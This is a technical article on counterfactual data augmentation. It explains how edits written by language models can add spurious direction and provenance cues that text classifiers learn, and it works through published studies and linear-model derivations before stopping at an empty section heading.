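# New spurious cues introduced by generated counterfactual text

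## Counterfactual training pairs and how they can add a cue

Counterfactual augmentation prepares training data for a text classifier, a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. An editor changes a labelled text just enough to make a different label correct. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair, and the classifier learns from both. This is meant to stop the classifier from relying on features that often accompany a label but are irrelevant to it. People did the editing at first, but language models now do much of it, and their output has its own regularities. If a model tends to add the same phrase whenever it turns a positive text negative, that phrase predicts "negative" in the new training data, and the classifier can learn the phrase instead of the sentiment.

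### Why classifiers use spurious features

A film review classifier learns from a few thousand reviews labeled positive or negative. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The simplest kind, a linear classifier over word counts, has one number (a weight) for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a review and outputs "positive" if the total is high enough. Larger models such as BERT, a neural network first trained on a large amount of general text, can also use word order and combinations of words, but training still strengthens whatever helps them match the labels. It does not distinguish "captivating", which expresses an opinion, from "horror", which names a genre that the reviewers in one dataset happened to dislike.

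A spurious feature is of this second sort, since it predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for one to arise. Some background factor must be informative about both the text and the label, and the link between that factor and the label must be able to change outside the training data. The paper's example is a classifier that detects a diagnosis from the patient records of several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and in how they write. Formatting and boilerplate then predict the diagnosis because they reveal the hospital, and accuracy drops on records from a hospital that was not in the training data. An ordinary test set does not expose the problem, since it usually comes from the same hospitals.

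### The human-edited datasets

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, set out to break such links by editing. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to revise film reviews from the IMDb collection so that each fit the opposite label, stayed coherent, and contained no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and ended with 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

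Their other task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers made four edited versions of each original pair from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset. For each of the two labels the pair did not have, they edited only the premise in one version and only the hypothesis in another. A separate group of workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

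The third instruction matters most for removing spurious cues. In linear classifiers trained on the original reviews, "romantic" counted toward a positive label. Suppose 60 positive and 40 negative originals contain the word, and editors reverse the sentiment of all 100 but leave the word in place. The combined data then contain 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "romantic", so the word no longer predicts the label. This works even if nobody knows beforehand that "romantic" is a problem, as long as editors see no reason to change it.

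The sentiment accuracies in the table, given in percent, support this. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier over word counts, and the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads words in sequence. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Training data | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
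| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last row matters because it holds the amount of data fixed. Compared with training on 3,400 originals, training on the mixed data lowered the accuracy of the SVM and BERT on original reviews by less than two points and raised it on revisions by 33 and 9 points. Classifiers trained only on originals fail on revisions partly because of the text that editors left unchanged. When Kaushik and colleagues cut the edited passages out of the training reviews, the SVM and the Bi-LSTM still reached 57.8% and 60.2% on ordinary reviews, while BERT, at 49.2%, did no better than chance. The text that helped the SVM and the Bi-LSTM on ordinary reviews points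 to the wrong label in a revised review.

In NLI, BERT trained on 1,670 original pairs scored 72.2% on originals but only 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. When all the revisions were added to the training data, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. The researchers also trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone, which can beat chance only if the hypothesis contains cues that predict the label. On original test pairs, it scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 originals and 44.0% after training on the same number of mixed pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7% on those test pairs.

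The high scores on revised text may partly come from models learning the workers' shared habits, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions. Text from other sources is a better check. With equal amounts of training data, BERT improved from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews when half of its training data were revisions. One older neural model got slightly worse on Amazon, but nearly every other comparison also showed an improvement.

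The argument about "romantic" applies only to words the editor leaves unchanged. A word the editor adds appears in the edited text but not in the original, so no matching occurrence under the opposite label cancels its association with the edited text's label. The developer wants that association when the word expresses sentiment, but the method does not remove it when the word only reflects how the editor writes.

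### From human editors to language models

Human editing was slow and costly. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it, and the whole study cost $10,778. Researchers soon looked for cheaper methods. In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sorted the methods from 66 studies into four groups: manual editing, models trained end to end to produce edits, two-step systems that find the words to change and then replace them, and prompting of large language models. An early automatic method, from Wang and Culotta (2020) in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the words that determine the label with their antonyms and assigned the opposite label. Such swaps are cheap, but Feder and colleagues point out that keyword replacement cannot guarantee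 fluent text.

Researchers next fine-tuned language models to edit sentences. For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 further on pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can add one of eight control codes, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete", and mark where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids" and the negation code, Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for children". It does not target a particular label, so people still had to label its output. Labelling took about 36 seconds per NLI edit after quality checks, compared with roughly two minutes to write an edit by hand. The training pairs for the negation code included the human edits from Kaushik's study, so Polyjuice could have picked up those workers' habits. Wu and colleagues warn that the model is biased towards some kinds of change and that, in some contexts, it is slightly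 more likely to produce negative words than positive ones.

By 2023 researchers were asking large language models to write the edits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, tested this on several language tasks and found that training a model to follow instructions may improve its edits, while making it larger did not by itself improve them as much as they had hoped. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human editors with three generators on sexist and hateful posts. In one example, Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", whereas ChatGPT replaced most of the sentence, producing "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers."

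A typical prompt closely resembles the old instructions to crowd workers. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) prompts GPT-4o to make "the minimal necessary change" that flips the sentiment, to preserve structure and meaning, and to follow a worked example in which "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie". The edits in Kaushik's datasets came from 518 people, whose individual quirks partly average out. Here, one model edits every text using the same prompt and example, so a quirk of that model can recur thousands of times.

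Some recent systems let the generator retry failed edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) passes each edit to a classifier and, if the predicted label has not changed, sends the edit back with feedback for another attempt. On film reviews, a single plain prompt changed a BERT classifier's prediction in 58.5% to 92.4% of cases, depending on which of three open models did the editing. The best version of the loop reached at least 98.5% with each model. However, much of this research uses "counterfactual" for an edit that changes a model's prediction, whereas training data need edits that change the correct label. If the checking classifier relies on a shortcut, an edit that triggers the shortcut will pass even if the correct label stays the same.

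### What counts as a generator artifact

A generator is the model that writes the edited texts. A generator artifact is a pattern that the model adds to those texts and that the intended label change did not require. An invented pair of one-line reviews, edited in both directions, illustrates this.

| Flip direction | Original | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | Great cast, and the ending is moving. | Weak cast, and the ending is simply dull overall. |
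| Negative to positive | Weak cast, and the ending is dull. | Great cast, and the ending is moving overall. |

Each original would have been a good edit of the other. The edit only needs to change "great" to "weak" and "moving" to "dull", so "simply" and "overall" are unnecessary additions. Suppose the generator adds them in the same way throughout the dataset.

"Simply" then appears only in edits that end up negative, although it could just as well come before "moving". It is a direction cue, an artifact that differs by flip direction and so predicts the new label by itself. Even a linear classifier will give it a negative weight, which will later lower the score of a review that calls a film "simply wonderful".

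"Overall" appears in both edits. It is a provenance cue, which shows only that a text was edited, and if the dataset has equally many edits in each direction, it carries no information about sentiment on its own. It can still do harm in combination with other words. For example, "horror" leans negative in the originals but positive in the edited texts, because editors flipped the label and left the word. A model flexible enough to tell the two kinds of text apart can learn both rules and apply whichever fits, which brings back the spurious feature that the pairs were meant to cancel. Kaushik and colleagues worried about this with their human edits. They trained BERT to distinguish original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the NLI data, it did hardly better than always choosing the most common class. A provenance cue also becomes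 a direction cue if the edits run only one way. In the sexism data that Sen and colleagues used, editors turned sexist posts into harmless ones and never the reverse, so any trace of editing went with the label "not sexist".

Three other faults can occur in the same dataset, each with a different cause. The plainest is a spurious feature left over from the original data because there were too few edits to cancel it. When Kaushik's team mixed their 1,707 revisions into 19,000 originals, the SVM scored 76.2% on revised reviews, compared with 87.3% on the balanced mix. Editing can also strengthen an existing spurious feature, as Joshi and He (2021) found for negation words in human-edited NLI pairs in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Finally, an edit may fail to change the text's true label. "Great cast, and the ending is touching", filed as negative,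 is a labelling error that a reader will catch. The same reader would miss an artifact such as "simply dull overall", because the label is right, the sentence is fine, and an artifact shows up only across many texts.

Human editors can create new cues too. *AutoCAD* (2022) lists this among the risks of manual rewriting and attributes it to the lack of variety in people's edits. Forbidding a known cue is not enough either. Feder and colleagues warn that people or programs told to rewrite NLI examples without negation may find another shortcut.

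The definition is also hard to apply to negation. If a generator writes "the ending is not moving", the label change in that sentence depends on the word "not". But the generator could have used "dull" instead of choosing "not" in text after text. Joshi and He describe the extreme case, in which every entailment in a dataset becomes a non-entailment through an inserted negation, so the classifier relies on negation alone. Each of those edits would be correct, but repeating the same choice so often would create the artifact.

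## When an editing habit predicts the label

When a generator adds a phrase to its edits, the labels the phrase appears with matter more than how often the generator adds it. The phrase's effect on a classifier depends on whether the generator adds it more often when flipping labels in one direction, how many edits go in each direction, and what else in the text the classifier can combine with it. Linear models let us state these conditions exactly and explain why editing works. The ideal case comes first because each failure breaks one of its assumptions.

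### The ideal edit

Joshi and He's toy model represents each text as a list of numerical features, some robust and some spurious. Only the robust features keep the same relation to the label wherever a text comes from. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features follow a normal distribution centred on μ_r in positive texts and on −μ_r in negative ones, and the spurious features do the same around μ_s and −μ_s. The classifier is a weighted sum of the features. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between this sum and the label, given unlimited training data.

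Suppose there is one feature of each kind, and both average +1 in positive texts and −1 in negative texts, with a variance of 1. Nothing in the data distinguishes them, so each gets a weight of 1/3. A robust classifier, which ignores the spurious feature, would have weights of 1/2 and 0.

Joshi and He represent an edit as a vector that lists how much it moves each feature. The ideal edit moves the robust features of a positive text by −2μ_r, from the centre of the positive class to the centre of the negative class, and moves those of a negative text by the same distance in the opposite direction. It leaves the spurious features unchanged, so they cancel as "romantic" did. Among texts labelled positive, the spurious feature averages +1 in originals and −1 in edited texts, and the reverse holds among texts labelled negative. The spurious feature therefore no longer predicts the label, and the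 regression returns a weight of 1/2 for the robust feature and 0 for the spurious one, the same weights as the robust classifier.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had already used similar linear models to explain why classifiers rely on spurious features. If the text determines the label, as when an annotator rates a finished review, a classifier gives the spurious feature no weight when it measures the causal feature perfectly, but some weight when the measurement is noisy. With every other constant in their formula set to 1, the causal and spurious weights are 1 and 0 without noise, 0.6 and 0.2 with a noise variance of 1, and 1/3 each with a variance of 3. Written words are not noisy in this sense, but the researchers argue that a neural network trained on limited data represents the causal feature imperfectly, which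 has a similar effect. If instead the label determines the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the wording, both features get weight even without noise. Joshi and He's model assumes this second case. In both cases, the less reliably a classifier measures sentiment, the more it can gain from any extra cue, including one introduced by a generator.

On both accounts, the editor intervenes to produce the review that would have existed if the opinion had been the opposite and everything else the same. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the words that human editors change behave like the causal feature. They replaced those words in the original training reviews with random ones and retrained an SVM. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. When they replaced all the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose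 by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when they replaced the edited words and by 13.6 when they replaced the rest. The results fit the theory, but the researchers call their analysis speculative because real text does not divide neatly into causal and non-causal variables.

The theory needs an edit that changes all of the relevant meaning and nothing else. Generators can miss on both sides.

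### Edits that change too little

In one of Joshi and He's examples, the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can turn the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking" or "two" with "three". If every edit changes the verb, a classifier trained on the resulting pairs can learn to rely only on verbs. It then fails on the hypothesis about three children, which a classifier trained on ordinary data might have got right.

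In the linear model, the number of children is a robust feature that the edits do not change. Its averages in the original and edited texts cancel as those of the spurious feature did, so its weight is also zero. Augmentation therefore removes the weight from any feature the editor did not change, even if that feature was good evidence.

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, a classifier trained with incomplete edits has a larger error than one trained without augmentation if the edits cover less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, of the robust signal μ_r. Because μ_r has length 1, this share is the squared length of μ_r1, the part of μ_r that the edits change. The proposition assumes that the spurious signal also has length 1, that all features have unit variance and are independent of each other given the label, and that spurious features carry no information about the label in the test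 data. "Error" here means the average squared gap between a classifier's output and the robust classifier's output, not the share of texts it gets wrong.

The threshold appears to be too high because of a slip in the proof. The edited and unedited robust features both depend on the label, so they are correlated with each other in the test data, and one term of the proof leaves this correlation out. The published error for incomplete edits is 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a. With the missing correlation restored, it becomes

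(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The error without augmentation is 1/6 in both versions, so the break-even point moves from 0.767 to 1/2. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but edits that cover 60% of the robust signal would help in this model, whereas the published formula predicts that they hurt.

A different calculation supports the corrected figure. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed incomplete edits with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes, and called the resulting narrow focus "myopia". They measured how closely each classifier's weights align with the robust classifier's. With Joshi and He's values, their formula gives a cosine of √a with augmentation and √(1/2) without it, so the two are equal when a is 1/2. If the spurious signal has squared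 length b instead of 1, both methods put the threshold at 1/(1 + b). The threshold falls as b grows because the classifier trained without augmentation relies more on the spurious signal. With b = 3, for example, augmentation helps once the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal.

The share a can't be measured directly in a real dataset, so neither 0.767 nor 1/2 is a target for data collection. The useful result is the dependence on coverage. Fan and colleagues expect augmentation to do well in sentiment analysis, where a text has relatively few causal features and an edit is likely to change most of them. A generator that makes every edit by negation would change far fewer of these features, even if each edit were correct. Joshi and He's experiments on human-edited pairs also support using varied edits. Generators can also edit the wrong passage, an error that Plyler and Chi (2025) model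 separately in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*.

### Edits that change too much

Joshi and He's definition of the edit vector allows an edit to change spurious features as well, but their analysis sets that part of the vector, where generator artifacts belong, to zero. The extension that follows is a new derivation, not a published result.

Let t measure how strongly a text shows one of the generator's habits, such as the number of times it contains a certain phrase, relative to the average for original texts. Assume that t is unrelated to the label in the originals, and that it averages c + dy in edited texts with new label y. The shift c is the same for every edited text. The term dy raises t in edits that end up positive and lowers it in edits that end up negative, or the reverse if d is negative.

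Now suppose that edited texts make up a share m of the training data, that a share p of them have a positive label, and that the two labels are equally common overall. The covariance of t with the label, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, is then simply the average of t times y. Originals contribute nothing to it. Edited texts with a positive label make up a share mp of the data and contribute c + d each. Those with a negative label make up a share m(1 − p) and contribute −(c − d) each. The sum is

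Cov(t, y) = m[d + c(2p − 1)].

In the invented pairs from the previous section, the provenance cue "overall" has c = 1 and d = 0, and the direction cue "simply" has c = 1/2 and d = −1/2. Most real habits will probably be mixtures of this kind.

**Direction-dependent edits.** If the edits run equally in both directions, p is 1/2 and the covariance is md. Balancing the data or generating more pairs does not remove this covariance, because it does not depend on the size of the dataset. The editing habit can be a change in length as well as a stock phrase. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model improve or degrade single qualities of chatbot answers, to train a model that scores such answers. They note that other properties may change along with the intended one, as when a clearer answer also becomes longer. If this happens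 in many pairs, length predicts which answer is better.

The regression does more than add such a cue to the robust feature. The table uses the earlier case of one robust and one spurious feature, and adds an artifact with a variance of 1 around its average. Half of the texts are edits, with equal numbers in each direction, and c is 0.

| Training data | Weight on robust feature | Weight on spurious feature | Weight on artifact |
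|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Originals and ideal edits | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Originals and edits, d = 1 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Originals and edits, d = 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The artifact reduces the classifier's weight on the robust feature and restores some of its weight on the old spurious feature. When the artifact predicts the labels of edited texts, the classifier can again use the spurious feature, which still predicts the label in the originals. With d = 2, the spurious feature regains more than a third of the weight it had before augmentation.

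When augmentation is one-sided, the shift c counts in full, as it would in the one-sided sexism data. The covariance is m(d + c) if every edit produces a positive text (p = 1) and m(d − c) if every edit produces a negative text. Checking the label counts will not reveal the problem, because every counterfactual pair in a two-label task contributes one text with each label. A paired dataset is therefore balanced even when all the originals had the same label.

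The same editing habit can predict either label, or neither, depending on the mix of labels among the originals. Suppose a phrase never occurs in originals, but the generator adds it to 30% of the edits that end up negative and 10% of those that end up positive. Then c is 0.2 and d is −0.1. With equal numbers of edits each way, the phrase predicts a negative label. Under a partial imbalance, where three quarters of the edits end up positive, the two shifts cancel and the phrase predicts neither label. If all the edits end up positive, it predicts a positive label.

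When augmentation is symmetric, with d equal to 0 and equal numbers of edits in each direction, the covariance is zero. In the linear model, the artifact is then also uncorrelated with the other features, so the regression gives it zero weight. Balancing the edits therefore helps, but it corrects only for the shift c.

The closest published result is in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which examines when a set of edited texts, without the originals, contains no single feature that predicts the label. Under strong independence assumptions, the paper finds that a feature is uninformative only if the original data were unbiased, the edit always changes whether the feature is present, or the edit flips the label half of the time. Counterfactual edits always flip the label, so the paper's formula implies that a word left in place has its bias reversed. If a word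 has a positive label in 90% of its original occurrences, it has one in 10% of its edited occurrences, and the bias cancels only when the two sets are combined.

Gardner and colleagues compared two sets of human edits. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the typical word had a flip rate of 43%, and almost no words in the edited questions reliably predicted the answer. In IMDb reviews, where every edit flipped the label, words were associated with labels in the edited texts much as they were in the originals. The researchers concede that their independence assumptions are unrealistic for human edits, and they warn that biased editing can introduce artifacts into data that had none.

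### How balanced edits can bring back an old shortcut

In the previous section's "horror" example, a classifier that recognises edited texts could follow an old shortcut in originals and reverse it in edits. The calculation below, also new, shows how much such a classifier could gain even from a perfectly symmetric artifact.

If a shortcut agrees with the label at rate r in the original texts, it agrees at rate 1 − r in the edited ones. In an even mixture of the two, it matches the label half the time, so a linear classifier gains nothing from it.

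Now let the classifier recognise edited texts from their artifacts, with accuracy q on originals and edited texts alike. Its two-part rule gives the right label in two situations. Either it has identified the kind of text correctly and the shortcut behaves as usual for that kind, or it has made a mistake about the kind of text and the shortcut is also an exception. If mistakes of the two sorts are independent, its accuracy is

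rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

For r = 0.9 and q = 0.95, that is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, so the classifier reaches 86% accuracy on balanced counterfactual data without using any words that express sentiment. In the linear model, the product of the artifact and the spurious feature covaries with the label, although neither does alone.

The formula can also be written as 1/2 + 2(r − 1/2)(q − 1/2), which makes its limits easier to see. The gain over guessing disappears if the old shortcut was useless (r = 1/2) or if edited texts are indistinguishable from originals (q = 1/2). A weak shortcut helps little even when the classifier spots edits well. With r = 0.6 and q = 0.95, accuracy is only 59%. Human edits can also be exploited this way. BERT recognised revised film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, and at that level a shortcut with r = 0.9 would yield about 72%.

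These figures describe what a classifier could learn from the training data, but they do not show that training finds the rule. Sentiment words usually predict the label with more than 86% accuracy, and a rule that combines two features is often harder to learn than a single-feature rule. The linear analyses above do not cover such combinations, and Gardner and colleagues did not test the inversion or how well a classifier must recognise edits for the inversion to help.

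If a classifier did learn the rule, ordinary testing could easily miss it. Test pairs from the same generator would contain the same artifacts, so a classifier that followed the rule would score well on them. New texts from users have not been through the generator, so most would look original and the classifier would apply the old shortcut, as if no augmentation had taken place. But it would invert the shortcut for a genuine review that resembled the generator's style.

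### When the generator guesses the context

Even an editor who adds no artifact may fail to produce the full range of texts that cancellation requires. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, proved this for a context-guessing machine, their term for any editor, human or automatic, that settles on the most probable reading of a text before changing it. Their result concerns label-preserving augmentation, in which the editor changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. This should make the classifier invariant, so that it gives the same output whatever the feature's value.

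Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful, for which the reviewer's opinion of the product is a spurious cue. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone about products they like and a negative tone about products they dislike. The tenth is sarcastic and writes in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like. Given a review with a positive tone, the generator writes a version with a negative tone, as if every such review came from a straightforward, satisfied reviewer. If the reviewer was sarcastic, the version with the opposite opinion should have had a neutral tone. From this edit, the classifier learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it doesn't learn how to treat neutral ones.

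This example works only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. If the data included them, the generator would correctly infer that a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product wrote each one, and it would produce a positive version, which would close the gap. The numerical counterexample in the paper's appendix is stronger because the gap remains even when the data include every possible text.

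There, a "text" is a single number X = Z + 2U. The spurious feature Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the background U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so X can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. When U is 0, changing Z turns 1 into −1, so an invariant classifier has to treat those two values alike. But an editor given 1 will guess that Z is −1 and U is 1, because this is twice as likely as the alternative, and will write 3. Given −1, the same editor writes −3. No edit connects 1 with −1, so the trained classifier can still separate positive numbers from negative ones, although a truly invariant classifier would treat all four values the same.

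Mouli and colleagues recommend giving the editor either contexts sampled according to their probability or all the likely contexts, so that less obvious readings also appear in the data. Their theorem does not extend directly to edits that flip the label. A language model that interprets every review in the most obvious way could plausibly leave similar gaps when it reverses the sentiment, most likely among sarcastic reviews, but that would need separate evidence.

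## What language models change when asked to flip a label

Counting how often a habit occurs in the originals and in the edits of each flip direction gives an estimate of its shifts c and d. Published studies rarely include these counts. Most report how much text the generator changed, how fluent the result is and how often the label flips, averaged over both directions. Evidence on how habits differ between directions comes mostly from small error analyses and printed examples.

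### Human and model edits of the same posts

Sen and colleagues compared human edits with edits by Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (a small open model trained to follow instructions) and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on two tasks, sexism and hate speech. The sexism data contained 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist posts, and crowd workers had edited only the sexist ones. The hate speech data contained 6,503 hateful and 5,759 harmless posts, and experts had edited both kinds. The instructions for ChatGPT and Flan-T5 closely followed those for the crowd workers and included an example of an edit that changed too many words.

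ChatGPT still changed far more than people did. In the table, distance is the average number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. Similarity measures how close the original and the edit are in meaning, as a language model represents it, with 1 for identical texts.

| Editor | Distance, sexism | Distance, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
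| Flan-T5 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| People | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Edits that produce a distance of 14 words could introduce many artifacts, but the distance does not show which ones. The hate-speech averages also combine both flip directions.

The researchers also used word lists to see which kinds of words changed. Both people and ChatGPT often made a sexist post harmless by deleting its gender words. ChatGPT turned "Women have more intuition than men" into "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender." In this dataset such deletions always lead to the non-sexist label, so they depend on flip direction by construction. A classifier can learn from them to treat posts that mention women as sexist, and the researchers warn about such false alarms. In the hate speech data, ChatGPT deleted gender and identity words more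 often than people did. The paper does not split those counts by direction, although it describes adding an identity word as a common way to make a post hateful.

Sen and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on equal amounts of data from each source. They tested it on posts from other datasets (four for hate speech, three for sexism) and on HateCheck, a suite of deliberately difficult cases. For hate speech, training with human edits worked best out of distribution, followed by training with ChatGPT's edits. For sexism, a random mixture of human and model edits worked best. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits gave poor results on both tasks. In the main comparisons, 29 of 30 differences were statistically significant, but with test sets this large even a small gap is significant. With Flan-T5 as the classifier instead of RoBERTa, the Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits helped more,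 but the best sources stayed the same.

### Edits that did not flip the label

The researchers mainly attribute the generators' weaker results to the many edits that did not change the label. They had given every edit the opposite of its original's label without checking it. Two of them later judged 100 edits per generator and task without looking at the originals, and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits had the wrong label. For ChatGPT alone, the rates were 14% and 42%, so the combined rates for Polyjuice and Flan-T5 were about 79% and 84%. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is just as sexist.

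Newer generators still sometimes fail to flip the label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label edits by five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the prompting method, people saw a changed label in 42% to 73% of edited sentences from film reviews and in 62% to 87% of edited news items. The largest model had the lowest figure, but each figure is based on only 45 edits. For NLI, the study reports 100% for every model. That is hard to reconcile with the moderate agreement among participants and with the results from language models used as automatic judges, which found a changed label in only 38% to 86% of cases.

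A wrong label makes an artifact more useful to the classifier, though it is not itself an artifact. If an edited post is still sexist but is labeled "not sexist", a classifier can predict that label from signs of editing but not from the post's meaning.

### One-sided edits in the sexism data

In the sexism data, signs of editing helped predict the label even when the labels were correct. Sen and colleagues drew balanced training sets in which 25% of the texts were edits, all labelled non-sexist, so 50% were sexist originals and the other 25% were non-sexist originals. The published counts fit this description. A balanced set with all 1,244 sexist originals has 2,488 texts, of which 622 are edits. The researchers later analysed 498 individual edits, which is 80% of 622, the same share they kept for training after setting aside a validation set.

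A classifier that can recognise edited texts but cannot detect sexism does best by labelling every edit non-sexist and every original sexist. This rule correctly labels the edits (25% of the dataset) and the sexist originals (50%), so its accuracy is 75%. If edits that all have the same label make up a share m of a balanced dataset, the rule's accuracy is 1/2 + m. In the hate-speech data, half of the texts were edits but both labels were equally common among them, so the same rule would do no better than guessing.

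Real classifiers recognise edits imperfectly. If a classifier recognises edits and originals with accuracy q, the rule's accuracy on the sexism data is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 1/4 + q/2.

That gives 70% for q = 0.9. At 77.3%, the rate at which BERT recognised human-edited film reviews, it gives about 64%.

Failed flips reduce the advantage that understanding sexism has over this rule. With ChatGPT's edits, a classifier that judged every post's meaning correctly would agree with 96.5% of the training labels, because 14% of a quarter of the texts would be mislabeled. With edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5, it would agree with only about 80%, slightly more than the 75% that a classifier could reach by spotting edits. However, those two generators change so few words that their edits may be hard to spot.

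Sen and colleagues did not measure how well a classifier could recognise the edits, so the 75% figure indicates how much opportunity RoBERTa had to use them as a cue, but is not evidence that it did. The human edits were also one-sided, but they still improved out-of-distribution results compared with training on originals alone. One-sidedness therefore cannot explain the ranking of the sources by itself, though it could contribute if ChatGPT's longer edits are easier to recognise than human ones.

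### Why ChatGPT's hate-speech edits were easier to learn

To find out which edits make good training examples, Sen and colleagues measured how easily a classifier learned each one. They used pointwise V-information, which compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probability a trained classifier gives to a text's assigned label with the probability it would give without seeing the text. With two balanced labels, a score near 1 means the classifier is almost certain of the assigned label, 0 means the text did not change that label's probability, and a negative score means the text lowered it.

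A regression then related the scores to the source of each edit, its distance from and similarity to the original, and the kinds of words that changed. On hate speech, ChatGPT's edits scored 0.060 higher than human edits with the other properties held fixed, while Flan-T5's scored 0.102 lower and Polyjuice's 0.127 lower. On sexism, the difference between ChatGPT's edits and human edits was 0.018, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that moderately difficult texts help a classifier generalise and that ChatGPT's hate-speech edits were too easy.

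The five easiest hate-speech edits all came from ChatGPT, and all five contain the word "filthy". Four of them call a neighbour or friend filthy because of nationality or religion. These four are correct edits, because they are hateful and "filthy" expresses the hatred. In the fifth, ChatGPT changed "corona is a cancer on the world" to a sentence that calls the virus "a filthy disease", and also corrected the capitalisation. That sentence attacks no group of people, so "hate" is the wrong label, yet the classifier assigned it with near certainty. A learned link between "filthy" and the label could explain this, but the sentence was also in the classifier's training data, and other words in it, such as "infecting", may have contributed.

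Five texts chosen for their extreme scores cannot show how often ChatGPT used the word "filthy". The paper's appendix includes the prompt for removing hate speech but not the one for adding it, so the word might have come from an example in the missing prompt.

Two explanations fit the scores. ChatGPT may write more blatant hate speech than people do, which makes the intended feature easier to see, or it may repeat phrases that the classifier picks up as a cue. Either would raise the score, because the score measures only the classifier's confidence in the assigned label. One result slightly favours the second explanation. ChatGPT's hate-speech edits scored higher than human edits with checked labels, even though 42% of ChatGPT's had the wrong label in the manual check and wrong labels usually lower the score. This could happen if the classifier treated ChatGPT's polite rewrites as "not hateful"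 even when the meaning stayed hateful. It could also happen if very blatant edits from not hateful to hateful outweighed the errors. Splitting the scores by flip direction, and by whether the label had really changed, would help to separate the two explanations.

There is similar evidence for hedged phrasing. Two of the five easiest sexism edits, both by ChatGPT, contain "regardless of gender" or "regardless of their gender". In these examples the phrase goes with the non-sexist label, but nobody has counted it across the dataset. The dataset also only includes edits from sexist to non-sexist, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would use the phrase when making a harmless post sexist. Words that give away the label are better documented in model-written NLI hypotheses.

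### Negation and copied sentences

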